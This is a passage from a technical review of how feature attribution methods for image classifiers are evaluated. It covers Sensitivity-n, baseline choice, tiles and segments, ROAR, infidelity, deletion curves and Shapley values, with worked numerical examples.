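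For the sigmoid and softplus, the ratio is very large when z is near zero and changes sign when z does, even though both functions increase everywhere. Units with z near zero can therefore dominate the attributions and shift them in either direction. In the early version of the paper, the attributions on such networks were concentrated on a few features.

The constant ε is supposed to prevent this, but it can only do so if it is fairly large. With the default of 0.0001 in *DeepExplain*, the ratio for a sigmoid can still reach nearly 5,000. The early version suggests using the slope at the origin instead whenever z is close to zero. That would remove the extreme values, but the ratio would still wrongly include the unit's output at z = 0.

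The *DeepExplain* documentation recommends ε-LRP only for ReLU and tanh. This limit applies to the version of the rule that was tested. Ancona and colleagues cite Arras and colleagues, who obtained interesting results with ε-LRP on LSTMs after changing how it treats products and avoiding the problematic nonlinearities. The changed rule can no longer be written as a gradient with substitute slopes, so it needs its own implementation.

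### Positive and negative evidence

All five methods produce signed attributions, and their scores came close to 1 for at least some n. Ancona and colleagues infer that inputs can contain negative evidence, meaning features that lower the target output, and that this evidence can be identified correctly from the attributions. The first conclusion is right, but high scores don't establish the second, because attributions with wrong signs can also score highly, as the previous section showed.

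Their other evidence is more direct because it doesn't rely on a correlation. When they removed the lowest-ranked pixels from the picture of a zero, the output rose, so those pixels had been lowering it, at least compared with the value that replaced them.

On Inception V3, the paper reports that all the gradient-based methods predicted signs poorly, and connects this with the grainy look of the heatmaps. Low scores at n = 1 would show that these methods disagree with the effects of single pixels, but not that they get the signs wrong. For example, attributions of (3, 2, 1) for effects of (1, 2, 3) have a correlation of −1 even though every sign is right. A direct measure of sign accuracy would be how often R_i and d({i}) have the same sign, leaving out pixels whose effect is too small to matter.

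Wrong signs can ruin a score. *AttributionLab* used an artificial task where the correct attributions are known. DeepSHAP, a relative of DeepLIFT, often gave contributing pixels the wrong sign, and its Sensitivity-n curve was negative. But low scores also have other causes, and they occur on networks other than Inception V3. When *Restricting the Flow* tested two other photo classifiers, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, by removing single pixels, every method scored in the lowest tenth of the scale.

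### Grey pixels in the digits

The zero baseline complicates the MNIST results because it is mid-grey in these images. Removing a stroke pixel erased half its ink, and removing a background pixel added the same amount of ink.

Most of a digit image is background. If 150 of the 784 pixels are part of the digit, a random set of 100 pixels contains about 19 digit pixels and 81 background pixels. The MNIST curves therefore largely measure how well attributions predict the effect of turning scattered background pixels grey.

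Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, showed that attributions can depend heavily on how the pixels are coded. They trained an MNIST network on pixels from 0 to 1, then built a second one for pixels from −1 to 0, keeping the same weights and adjusting the first-layer biases to cancel the shift exactly. Both networks gave the same predictions and gradients for every digit, but the maps from Gradient × Input, LRP and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline differed between them.

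For Gradient × Input, the difference is easy to calculate. Let s be the slope of the output with respect to one pixel when the coding runs from 0 to 1. The third row adds the coding from the Sensitivity-n experiments, where the range is twice as wide and the slope half as large:

| Background value, ink value | Attribution if the pixel is ink | Attribution if it is background |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | s | 0 |
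| −1, 0 | 0 | −s |
| −1, 1 | s/2 | −s/2 |

In the first coding, background pixels can't receive any attribution, and in the second, ink pixels can't. Setting pixels to zero erases ink in the first coding and leaves the background unchanged, while in the second it turns background into ink and leaves existing ink unchanged. A Sensitivity-n test with a zero baseline would therefore measure the effect of changing strokes in the first coding and empty space in the second, even though the two networks classify every digit identically.

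This narrows the claim that background pixels matter. Integrated Gradients highlighted the hole in the handwritten zero, and greying many pixels there lowered the score. This showed that the network gives a higher score to an empty hole than to a grey one, which is a sensible thing for it to have learned. But the result depends on using grey as the baseline. If the baseline had been the background value, the hole could not have mattered, whatever the network had learned.

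Choosing the background value as the baseline isn't a complete solution either. When Kindermans and colleagues added a constant to the images, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gave the same map for both networks they compared, because the darkest value shifted by the same constant. When they added a checkerboard pattern instead, the maps differed. The difference x − x̄ stays the same only if the baseline changes by the same amount as the input at every pixel.

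The comparison between methods is still fair in one respect, since the attributions and the removals both used zero as the baseline. Zero is built into the formulas for Gradient × Input and ε-LRP, so these methods allow no other choice. The curves show how well each method predicts the effect of greying pixels, and another baseline could rank the methods differently.

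## Removing pixels, patches or segments

Sensitivity-n scores tend to be low on large photographs with any attribution method, in large part because the features removed are single pixels. A 224 × 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels, and setting a random fifth of them to the baseline covers the picture in fine specks without hiding any object in it.

Suppose a dog's face fills a tenth of the photograph, and each random set contains a fifth of the picture. How much of the face disappears depends on what the test removes:

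| Unit of removal | Units in the photograph | Units in each set | Share of the face removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pixel | 50,176 | 10,035 | 19–21% |
| 8 × 8 tile | 784 | 157 | 12–28% |
| Segment of about 500 pixels | 100 | 20 | 0–40% |

The last column gives the range for roughly 95% of random sets, assuming that the tiles and segments fit the outline of the face. With single pixels, every set affects the face in nearly the same way, so the attribution sums are nearly the same too. The output also varies with the accidental pattern of the removed pixels, which no sum of attributions can predict, and this variation hides the small differences between sets. Without it, the 
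small size of the differences would not matter, because a correlation ignores scale.

Tiles can make the differences larger. Write s² for the variance of the attributions across pixels and p for the fraction of the image removed. The sum over n scattered pixels has a variance of about n(1 − p)s². If the attributions are constant within each tile of m pixels, the sum over n/m tiles has a variance of about

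$$\frac{n}{m}(1-p)(ms)^2 = m \cdot n(1-p)s^2$$

which is 64 times as large for 8 × 8 tiles. Suppose the removal effects follow these sums apart from a random disturbance of fixed size. A score of 0.04 for single pixels then becomes about 0.30 for tiles. If the attributions instead vary independently from one pixel to the next, they mostly cancel within each tile, and the variance does not grow at all. Switching to tiles therefore helps smooth attribution maps more than grainy ones.

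Neighbouring pixels in a photograph also resemble each other. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* points out that removing one pixel destroys very little information while the pixels around it remain. For this reason, one version of infidelity, a related test, removes squares of pixels. A network can still recognise fur when a fifth of its pixels are missing, but not when the whole patch of fur is gone.

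Low scores are also hard to measure. With 100 random sets, the sampling error for one photograph is about 0.1, more than twice a score of 0.04 but only a third of a score of 0.30.

### Tiles on two photo classifiers

In 2020, *Restricting the Flow* compared pixels with tiles on ResNet-50 and VGG-16, which were already old networks by then. The test used 1,000 random ImageNet photographs and a baseline of zero. With 8 × 8 tiles, the scores rose from the lowest tenth of the scale, where the methods were hard to tell apart, to about 30%. (The published single-pixel curves cover only ResNet-50.)

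The ranking depended on how much of the image the test removed. Occlusion-8×8, the equivalent of Occlusion-1 for tiles, was best for small sets, and its score is perfect by construction for sets of one tile. Above 2,000 pixels, or about 31 tiles, the paper's own Per-Sample Bottleneck was best on both networks. The paper equates 2,000 pixels with 2% of the image, but they make up about 4% of a 224 × 224 pixel photograph.

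The Per-Sample Bottleneck adds noise to an intermediate layer of the network. It adjusts the noise at each location to let through as little information as possible while keeping the classification correct. A location's attribution is the amount of information, in bits, that it still transmits. On ResNet-50, the noise goes into a layer with 28 × 28 locations. Tiles of 8 × 8 pixels also divide the photograph into 28 × 28 parts, so the method works at almost exactly the resolution of the test. It also smooths its maps, which should help with tiles, according to the calculation above.

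The comparison also favoured the new method because *Restricting the Flow* tuned its own method's settings on a different tile-removal test, while the competing methods ran with the settings their inventors had suggested. That test removes tiles in order of attribution, once from highest to lowest and once from lowest to highest, and measures the area between the two output curves.

Occlusion-8×8 scored only 0.162 on that test with 8 × 8 tiles on ResNet-50, while the Per-Sample Bottleneck scored 0.572. Only the plain gradient and random attributions did worse than Occlusion-8×8. The two scores were similar with 14 × 14 tiles, at 0.130 and 0.571. So a method can perfectly predict the effect of removing each tile alone and still be poor at choosing which hundred tiles to remove together.

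### Segments instead of tiles

A square tile may contain half an ear and half a curtain. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* introduces Seg-Sensitivity-n, which first divides the image into about 100 segments of similar colour and then removes random sets of segments. The segments come from SLIC, a standard algorithm for this purpose. Everything else works as in the original score, except for the value that a segment S receives. The published formula is

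$$R_S = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} |R_i|$$

This is the average of the pixels' absolute attributions, not the sum of the attributions. The paper's text calls it the average attribution, so the absolute values may be a notation error. Taken literally, they would count all negative evidence as positive.

Even without the absolute values, an average departs from the property that Ancona and colleagues defined. The removal effect of a segment depends on all its pixels, so a large segment of moderately important pixels can matter more than a small segment of very important ones. Take an additive model with three segments and exactly correct attributions:

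| Segment | Pixels | Attribution of each pixel | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.04 | 4 |
| B | 200 | 0.03 | 6 |
| C | 400 | 0.02 | 8 |

The averages fall in equal steps as the removal effects rise, so the correct attributions score −1, whether the test removes one segment or two. The correct attributions score 1 if each segment receives the sum of its attributions instead of their average.

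But with sums, a map can score well just by reflecting the area of the removed segments. Sets with the same number of segments contain different numbers of pixels, and larger areas usually have larger effects. In the same example, a map that gives every pixel the same attribution would score 0.98 with sums, although it carries no information about the model. With averages, this map has no score.

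Tiles of equal size avoid both problems, because the average is then the sum divided by a constant. SLIC tends to produce segments of similar size, so the errors on real photographs should be much smaller than in the example. The attribench documentation describes the segmented test as masking random sets of superpixels (another word for these segments) but does not specify how a segment gets its value. Anyone who reports the score should state which rule they used.

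With tiles or segments, the test also uses only the sum of the attributions in each unit, so rearranging them within a unit doesn't change the result. For 8 × 8 tiles, it uses 784 sums, each over 64 pixels. A good score on tiles therefore supports claims about regions, but showing whether the network relies on a thin outline or a single bright dot requires testing smaller units.

### How stable the segmented score is

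*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* tested its new score on 256 correctly classified images from each of eight datasets. Two contain small greyscale images (MNIST and FashionMNIST), three contain small colour images (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN), and three contain 224 × 224 pixel photographs (ImageNet, Caltech-256 and Places-365). The 2022 preprint covers 14 attribution methods. The 2024 journal version adds XRAI, Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM and lists 17, but the number in its text is still 14.

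To measure noise, the study computed both scores 100 times for every image, with new random sets each time. For each image, it divided the squared mean of the 100 results by their variance. This signal-to-noise ratio was higher for segments than for pixels on all eight datasets, and the gain was largest on the three sets of photographs. Comparing the variance between repeated measurements of one image with the variance over all images gave the same result.

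The paper attributes the gain to the smaller number of possible subsets, but the sampling error hardly depends on that number. The higher correlation is enough to explain the gain. From the sampling error of a correlation ρ over k sets, the expected signal-to-noise ratio is roughly

$$\frac{\rho^2 (k-1)}{(1-\rho^2)^2}$$

With 100 sets, this gives 0.16 for a score of 0.04 and about 11 for a score of 0.30.

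The study also tested whether each metric ranks the attribution methods in the same order on different images. It used Krippendorff's α, a statistic that researchers normally apply to human raters. α is 1 when every image produces the same ranking and 0 when the rankings agree no better than chance. It was rather low for most metrics, so a ranking from a handful of images is unreliable. On the photographs, α was higher for Seg-Sensitivity-n than for the pixel version.

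Neither result shows that the segmented score is more accurate. A score that always ranked smooth maps higher, whether or not they matched the network, would also have little noise and high consistency. In the three-segment example, the wrong score of −1 would be the same on every repetition.

### Metrics that disagree

The same study compared 14 metrics of attribution quality and found mostly low correlations between them. Extending earlier work by Tomsett and colleagues, it concluded that these metrics do not necessarily measure the same thing. The correlations are averages over the attribution methods, so they mainly show that the metrics differ on which images a given method explains well. Two metrics could differ in this way and still rank the same method best overall.

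Comparing the methods with random attributions gives more direct evidence. On the photographs and both CIFAR datasets, two groups of methods did well on different metrics. One group produces coarse maps and includes Grad-CAM, as well as LIME and KernelSHAP, which work on segments. The other group, which includes DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP, uses modified gradients and produces fine-grained maps. The paper suggests judging fine-grained maps by single pixels and coarse maps at a larger scale, as a hypothesis that needs more research.

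That proposal makes sense if the two groups of methods measure different things, but it would also mean testing each method in the way that favors it. Pixel attributions can always be summed over tiles, so it would be fairer to test every method at several unit sizes and publish all the curves. A coarse map would then score poorly at the pixel scale, correctly reflecting its lack of detail there.

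Which method scores better also depends on the dataset. DeepSHAP averages DeepLIFT over many baseline images, which takes much more computation. It beat DeepLIFT on 60–80% of ImageNet images under most metrics, but on MNIST, DeepLIFT did better on the majority of images under almost all metrics. The study therefore recommends running a new comparison for each use case, starting with a small pilot (64 images in its own example) to find metrics that rank methods consistently and do not duplicate each other. A metric that consistently measures something irrelevant could still meet both criteria.

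### What replaces a pixel

The choice of replacement value can reverse a score even when the model is linear. Take S = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ with brightness values of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4:

| Replacement | Effect of removing x₁ | Effect of removing x₂ | Effect of removing x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Mid-grey (0.5) | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 |

Attributions that are exact for a black baseline score 1 if the test paints the pixels black and −1 if it paints them grey. Both rows are correct for the model, because x₃ raises the output compared with black and lowers it compared with grey. So a score is hard to interpret unless the attribution method and the test use the same baseline.

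*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* considers three replacements:

- The dataset mean, which is zero after the usual normalisation. Pixels that were already close to the mean hardly change, and a large block of constant colour can preserve the shape of what it covers.
- Random values between 0 and 1. These break up shapes, but they add even more artificial fine detail than a constant does. They also aren't neutral, since the normalised pixels have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The noise averages 0.5, so it brightens the image by half a standard deviation wherever it appears.
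- A blurred copy of the image. This adds little fine detail but may leave much of the original information in place.

The study measured how much the choice of replacement matters by correlating each metric's results across different replacements on ImageNet. The published table omits Sensitivity-n but covers several related tests, including deletion and insertion. Deletion removes features in order from highest to lowest attribution, and insertion adds them to a blank image in the same order.

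| Test | Mean and blur | Mean and random | Blur and random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion of pixels | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Deletion of segments | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Insertion of pixels | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

The paper concludes that different replacements generally provide redundant information, and advises choosing one that suits the data instead of trying many. That is reasonable for the mean and blur, but harder to accept for insertion, where random values produce quite different results. Tomsett and colleagues had also found that swapping zeros for noise strongly influenced the scores. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of replacement values, which may be why it depends on them more. Sensitivity-n removes up to 80% of the features, so it resembles deletion at some points of its curve and insertion at others. Its dependence on the replacement probably grows with n.

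Zero remains a common replacement value. Chrabaszcz (2025) scored attributions by Pearson correlation after replacing regions with zeros. Kernel SHAP, one of the methods tested, also used zeros to compute its attributions. Using the same replacement for both the attributions and the test is correct, as the linear example shows, but the result holds for zeros and may not hold for blurring.

### Images unlike the training data

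Sundararajan and colleagues' objection that altered images may resemble nothing in the training data also applies to Sensitivity-n. Replacing pixels in a photograph creates sharp edges everywhere, and the network may respond to them arbitrarily. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* acknowledges this possible problem, says its exact impact is unclear, and limits its pixel-deletion test to 15% of the pixels to keep the images closer to real ones. The largest sets in a Sensitivity-n curve are more than five times that size.

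The objection is weaker against a correlation than against a plot of falling output. If specks lower the target output by the same amount for every set of n pixels, they do not affect the score. If the amount varies between sets, the variation mostly acts as noise that lowers every method's score, but it could still favour some methods. Replacing a pixel with the mean creates a sharper edge if the pixel was far from the mean. Gradient × Input also multiplies by that distance, so its score might rise because it predicts where the artificial edges are strongest.

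Removing tiles also reduces the problem, because an 8 × 8 tile has 32 sides where replaced and original pixels meet, compared with 256 for 64 isolated pixels.

A more basic reply is that a trained network has a definite output for every possible input, and the test only checks whether the attributions predict those outputs. Several attribution methods also depend on unnatural images. Integrated Gradients, for example, uses gradients at faded copies of the photograph.

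Unnatural inputs can be necessary for finding out which features a model uses. Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, are always equal in the data, and one model computes x₁ while another computes x₂. The models agree on every real input, so distinguishing them requires changing one feature without the other, which creates an input that never occurs in the data.

The trouble is that a model's behaviour on such inputs may have nothing to do with its predictions. Consider a third model,

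$$S = x_1 + 5(x_1 - x_2)^2$$

which also agrees with the others on all real data. At the input (1, 1) its output is 1. Removing the first feature raises the output to 5, removing the second raises it to 6, and removing both lowers it to 0. Occlusion-1 gives (−4, −5) and scores perfectly at n = 1. These attributions describe the squared term, which has been zero for every prediction the model ever made on real data.

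We need more evidence than the score to tell which of the two examples a real network resembles. If somebody wants to know how the model would react to damaged or altered images, (−4, −5) is the right answer. But a high score on speckled images is weak evidence about why the model classified an ordinary photograph as a dog. The evidence would be stronger if several replacement values gave similar results, because an accidental response to grey specks is unlikely to recur with blurring.

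### Retraining after removal

ROAR (Remove And Retrain), a procedure by Hooker and colleagues, tries to avoid unnatural inputs. It greys out the pixels with the highest attributions in every image, retrains the network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. If the attributions identified the important pixels, accuracy should fall sharply. The new network has seen grey pixels throughout its training, so it should learn that they carry no information, and a fall in accuracy can no longer be due to their being unfamiliar.

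This is an advantage over simple deletion, but it takes a lot of computation because ROAR requires training a new network for each combination of attribution method and amount of removal. With 17 methods and five amounts, that makes 85 networks for one dataset.

The main objection to ROAR is that retraining changes what the test measures. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* leaves ROAR out of its comparison for this reason. If a model computes x₁, and x₁ and x₂ are always equal, the correct attribution is all to x₁. After x₁ is removed, the retrained network uses x₂ and is as accurate as before, so ROAR would count the correct attribution as a failure. ROAR measures how much information about the answer remains in the data, whereas Sensitivity-n concerns the features that one particular model uses.

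The paper adds that retraining doesn't guarantee that the replaced pixels become uninformative. If the attributions trace the outline of a handwritten 7, replacing those pixels with grey leaves a grey 7. The retrained network can recognize the digit from that grey shape, so an attribution method that found exactly the right pixels would again get a poor result.

ROAR therefore suits questions about data, such as which pixels any classifier would need. It can't replace Sensitivity-n, which needs the effects of removing many random sets of features from a single input to a single model. A developer who controls the training can instead cover random tiles of the training images with the baseline value from the start. Images with missing tiles then belong to the training distribution, and the network tested is the one people will use. Doing this for a network that somebody else has already trained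 would again mean explaining a different model.

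## Infidelity and other tests based on removal

Several tests leave the model as it is and, like Sensitivity-n, compare attributions with what happens when the input changes. They are easy to confuse because they share vocabulary and sometimes names. They differ in what they remove, what they take the attributions to predict, and how they score the match:

| Test | What it removes | What the attributions predict | Score |
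|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity-n | Random sets of n features, for many n | The removal effect, as a sum | Pearson correlation for each n |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of one chosen size | The removal effect, as a sum | Pearson correlation |
| Single-feature correlation | One feature at a time | The effect of that feature | Pearson correlation |
| Infidelity | Any random change to the input | The change in output, as a weighted sum | Mean squared error |
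| Deletion curve | The highest-ranked features first | Only the order of removal | Area over the output curve |

The single-feature correlation comes from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018). A catalogue of metrics from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) lists it among those that zero features individually or in small groups. If the test zeroes every feature once, it is the Sensitivity-n score at n = 1, so Occlusion-1 gets a perfect score by construction.

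Faithfulness correlation, from Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), is Sensitivity-n calculated at one set size, n, which the user chooses along with a baseline. A published faithfulness correlation is hard to interpret without its n, because the score can vary widely with set size. Occlusion-1's score on the earlier four-feature model, x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃x₄, ranged from 1.00 to −0.64.

### Deletion curves

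A deletion test removes features from the highest attribution down and produces a curve of outputs. Samek and colleagues (2017) summarise the result as the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, write out for a single input. With a fixed baseline, it is the average removal effect

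$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L} d(S_k)$$

where S_k contains the k features with the highest attributions and L is the number of steps. Higher values are better. The attributions affect only the order, so (3, 2, 1) and (300, 2, 1) always get the same result.

For the four-feature model, the calculation gives:

| Attributions | Order of removal | d after 1, 2, 3 and 4 steps | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|
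| Occlusion-1: (1, 2, 3, 3) | 3, 4, 2, 1 | 3, 3, 5, 6 | 3.4 |
| Integrated Gradients: (1, 2, 1.5, 1.5) | 2, 3, 4, 1 | 2, 5, 5, 6 | 3.6 |
| Best possible order | 3, 2, 1, 4 | 3, 5, 6, 6 | 4.0 |

Features 3 and 4 play identical roles in the model, but the best order removes one of them first and the other last, because once one is gone, removing the other changes nothing. A method that gives such features equal attributions can't reliably find this order.

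This problem disappears if the model is additive. Removing a feature then lowers the output by the same amount no matter when it is removed, so the output falls fastest when the features with the largest attributions are removed first. *The Directed Prediction Change* (Iselborn, Dembinsky et al., 2025) similarly proves that attributions are optimal for a deletion test if they satisfy Sensitivity-n for all n along every path of removals and their ranking stays consistent along the way. The converse is false, because a deletion test uses only the order of the attributions.

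### Infidelity

Yeh and colleagues proposed infidelity as a generalisation of the Sensitivity-n score. Let I be a random change that the test subtracts from the input x, and let Φ be the vector of attributions. Then

$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^\top \Phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big]$$

The product IᵀΦ, the sum of I_iΦ_i over all features, is the fall in output that the attributions predict. The inner bracket is the actual fall. Infidelity is the mean squared difference between the two, so lower is better.

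In this formula, Φ_i works like a slope, since the test multiplies it by the size of the change. To get back to removal, let I move a random set T of features to the baseline, and write R_i = (x_i − x̄_i)Φ_i. The formula becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_T\Big[\Big(\sum_{i \in T} R_i - d(T)\Big)^2\Big]$$

This is the mean squared error in the Sensitivity-n equations. If T can be any set of n features, infidelity is zero exactly when the attributions satisfy Sensitivity-n.

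One of Yeh and colleagues' two objections to the correlation is that Ancona and colleagues always set the removed features to zero, whereas a user might care about several baselines, a random baseline or a mixture of set sizes. This is a fair criticism of the original procedure, but one could just as well correlate the predicted and observed changes for any random perturbation I.

The second complaint is that a correlation depends only on second-order moments (variances and covariances) and is harder to optimise. For a single set size, the difficulty is slight, because the attributions with the smallest squared error also have the highest possible Sensitivity-n score. Squared error has a clearer advantage when a test mixes set sizes, because a correlation pooled across sizes is misleading.

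### What squared error adds, and what it costs

A standard identity shows how the two measures are related. Write A for the summed attributions of a set, bars for averages over the sets, σ for standard deviations and r for the correlation between A and d. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[(A - d)^2] = (\bar{A} - \bar{d})^2 + (\sigma_A - r\sigma_d)^2 + (1 - r^2)\,\sigma_d^2$$

The first term is large if the sums are too high or too low on average, and the second if they vary too much or too little. Only the third remains when one adjusts the attributions to their best scale and constant. For pairs in the four-feature model, the three terms are:

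| Attributions | Wrong average | Wrong spread | Imperfect correlation | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion-1: (1, 2, 3, 3) | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 1.50 |
| Integrated Gradients: (1, 2, 1.5, 1.5) | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Lowest infidelity: (1.5, 2.5, 2, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The two methods tie on infidelity for different reasons. Integrated Gradients has the best possible correlation, and adding 0.5 to each of its attributions would make it optimal for infidelity too.

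Squared error can also distinguish between methods that have the same correlation. On the quadratic model in the section on the correlation score, Occlusion-1, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input all scored exactly 1, although they disagreed about every feature. Their infidelities for pairs of features are 4, 16 and 16. Unlike the correlation, infidelity is also defined when all the removal effects are equal or when there is only one set to remove.

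Unlike a correlation, infidelity has no natural scale. If a network's logits and the attributions both double, the predicted classes and the sensitivity-n correlations stay the same, but infidelity quadruples. Averaging infidelity over images gives the most weight to images with large removal effects. Grad-CAM can score very badly simply because its attributions are on a different scale.

To make the comparison fair, Yeh and colleagues multiplied each explanation by the factor that gave it the lowest infidelity. Their published figures therefore don't test whether attributions have the right size, though squared error without this scaling would. With the best factor for each method, the errors of 4, 16 and 16 above shrink to 0.02, 0.16 and 0.06. If the factor can be negative, an attribution map with every sign reversed gets the same infidelity as the original.

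### The attributions with the lowest infidelity

Because the error is quadratic in Φ, one can calculate the best attributions directly. Yeh and colleagues give the solution as

$$\Phi^* = \Big(\int I I^\top d\mu\Big)^{-1} \int I I^\top \, \mathrm{IG}(x, I)\, d\mu$$

where μ is the distribution of I, and IG(x, I) is the average gradient on the line from x − I to x. They describe this as a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients. The formula needs less than that suggests. The product IᵀIG(x, I) is simply f(x) − f(x − I), so

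$$\Phi^* = \big(\mathbb{E}[I I^\top]\big)^{-1}\, \mathbb{E}\big[I\,(f(x) - f(x - I))\big]$$

This is ordinary least squares, with the random changes as inputs and the changes in output as the values to predict. It requires no gradients. The matrix E[IIᵀ] is invertible only if the changes vary in enough directions. When it isn't, as on digits whose background pixels are already zero, the paper either adds a small constant to the matrix's diagonal or fits the R_i directly, using 1 as the input for each removed feature.

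The solution depends on the distribution of I. For the four-feature model, each way of choosing the sets has its own winner:

| Sets the test removes | Best attributions | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| Each feature alone | (1, 2, 3, 3) | 0 |
| Every pair | (1.5, 2.5, 2, 2) | 0.50 |
| All four features at once | Any that add up to 6 | 0 |
| All sets, with Shapley weights | (1, 2, 1.5, 1.5) | 1.23 |

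If the test removes one feature at a time, infidelity is zero exactly when Sensitivity-1 holds, so Occlusion-1 is optimal. If it removes all the features at once, only the completeness equation remains, so every complete attribution is optimal. Yeh and colleagues also propose adding Gaussian noise to the baseline, which turns this one equation into many slightly different ones and so can single out a solution. If the test changes one feature by a tiny amount, the best Φ approaches the gradient.

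The Shapley value in the last row averages a feature's effect over all orders of removal:

$$R_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(N - |S| - 1)!}{N!}\,\big[d(S \cup \{i\}) - d(S)\big]$$

The bracket is the additional fall in the output when feature i is removed after the features in S, and the fraction is the share of removal orders in which exactly those features come before i. In the four-feature model, removing feature 3 lowers the output by 3 if feature 4 is still there and by 0 otherwise. Each case covers half the orders, so feature 3 gets 1.5.

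These values minimise the squared error when each set of k features has the weight

$$\frac{N - 1}{\binom{N}{k}\,k\,(N - k)}$$

The weight is infinite at k = N. No probability distribution can include such a weight, so it has to be treated as a constraint that the attributions be complete. Leaving out the full set gives attributions of (1.35, 2.35, 1.85, 1.85) in the example, which add up to 7.4 instead of 6. The weights also concentrate on very small and very large sets. For the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit, the single pixels together get 196 times as much weight as all the sets of 392 pixels together.

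Sarpong and Commey note that KernelSHAP, a common program for estimating Shapley values, and certain weighted regressions compute the same quantity. KernelSHAP therefore has the same advantage as LIME in tests that remove random sets.

### Testing a method on its own training task

Yeh and colleagues used these optima as new attribution methods. One of them, Square, fits the attributions to the effects of removing random squares of pixels. They then measured infidelity by removing random squares, averaging over 50 images per dataset:

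| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1.88 | 16.03 | 0.24 |
| KernelSHAP | 1.20 | 5.78 | none |
| Square | 0.46 | 2.27 | 0.04 |

KernelSHAP has no ImageNet result because it produced only noise, even after the authors grouped the pixels into 2 × 2 blocks. Square had the lowest infidelity in every case, which they call expected because it optimises infidelity directly. When they changed the test to use Shapley weights, SHAP had the lowest infidelity instead.

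The choice of test therefore partly determines which method scores best. Square's result is still informative, because a regression that predicts the effects of new random squares captures something true about the model. Square is probably the right method for anyone who wants to know what happens when squares are removed. But the comparison gives no reason to prefer it for other kinds of removal. Square also used 20,000 sampled changes for each explanation, which takes far more computation than Integrated Gradients.

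A fairer test would use removals that none of the methods were fitted to. One could fit the attributions with squares and test them with segments, or change the replacement value between fitting and testing. If Square still scored best, that would be evidence that its attributions reflect something more general about the network. Testing on new random squares can't provide this evidence, no matter how many are used.

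The same paper reports an experiment in which 16 participants saw explanations of two image classifiers. Each picture had a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other. One classifier relied on the animal and the other on the caption, and participants guessed which half each one used. Their guesses were right 47% of the time with the plain gradient, 50% with a smoothed gradient and 53% with Integrated Gradients, all close to chance. With the explanation that minimised infidelity, they were right 88% of the time.

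That explanation came from removing the left or right half of the picture, so the two possible answers were built into its design. It is good evidence for matching the removals to the question, but weaker evidence about infidelity as a general measure, because someone explaining an unfamiliar model rarely knows the possible answers in advance.

### Why the criteria disagree

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes the model. Shanklin and colleagues ask why different tests of faithfulness rank explanations differently. They split each test into the comparisons it makes, the method for assessing each one and the rule for combining the results. Eight existing criteria fit this scheme, including infidelity, faithfulness correlation and AOPC.

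Their scheme also covers two tests that need only a selection of important features. Comprehensiveness is the fall in output after removing the selected features, and sufficiency is the fall after removing everything else. Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four features where three attributions each win one criterion. The selection consists of the two highest-ranked features, and infidelity removes one feature at a time:

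| Attributions | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

At n = 1, sensitivity-n gives the three attributions scores of 1.00, −0.10 and −0.36 on this model. The published values also determine the removal effects of four of the six pairs, and over those four the scores are −0.82, −0.07 and 0.78, so the ranking reverses. The model has strong interactions, since removing features 3 and 4 separately lowers the output by only 2 and 1, but removing them together lowers it by 19.

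Shanklin and colleagues consider three explanations for such disagreements. People might have rival ideas of faithfulness, make the same idea precise in different ways, or measure the same precise quantity with different errors. They argue for the second. The same list of attribution scores can be read as a prediction of removal effects, a ranking or a selection of features, and each reading calls for a different test.

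This is convincing for the example above, because the disagreement remains even when one calculates every quantity exactly. It would be less convincing for small differences between published scores, which may just be sampling error. Also, if several tests are legitimate, the inventor of a method can choose a test on which it scores best, so one has to justify the test by the intended use, preferably before anyone sees the results.

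Their main case is American lending law, which requires lenders to give the principal reasons for refusing credit. Suppose a short credit history and high credit utilisation raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only if both are present. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value splits the 4 into 2 and 2, so a letter giving the two largest reasons would list late payments and inquiries. But correcting utilisation alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors.

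Occlusion-1 would give 4 to each interacting factor and name both, although fixing the second gains nothing once the applicant has fixed the first. Shanklin and colleagues point out that it also has the opposite weakness. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither gets credit. They conclude that the purpose of the letter gives reasons for and against the Shapley ranking but not a complete rule to replace it.

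### A test without random samples

Infidelity and Sensitivity-n need many runs of the model, and their results vary with the random draws. Iselborn and colleagues propose a deterministic alternative to infidelity for local attributions such as the gradient. Their test moves features to the baseline in 20 steps, once starting with the highest attributions and once starting with the lowest, and measures the area between the two curves.

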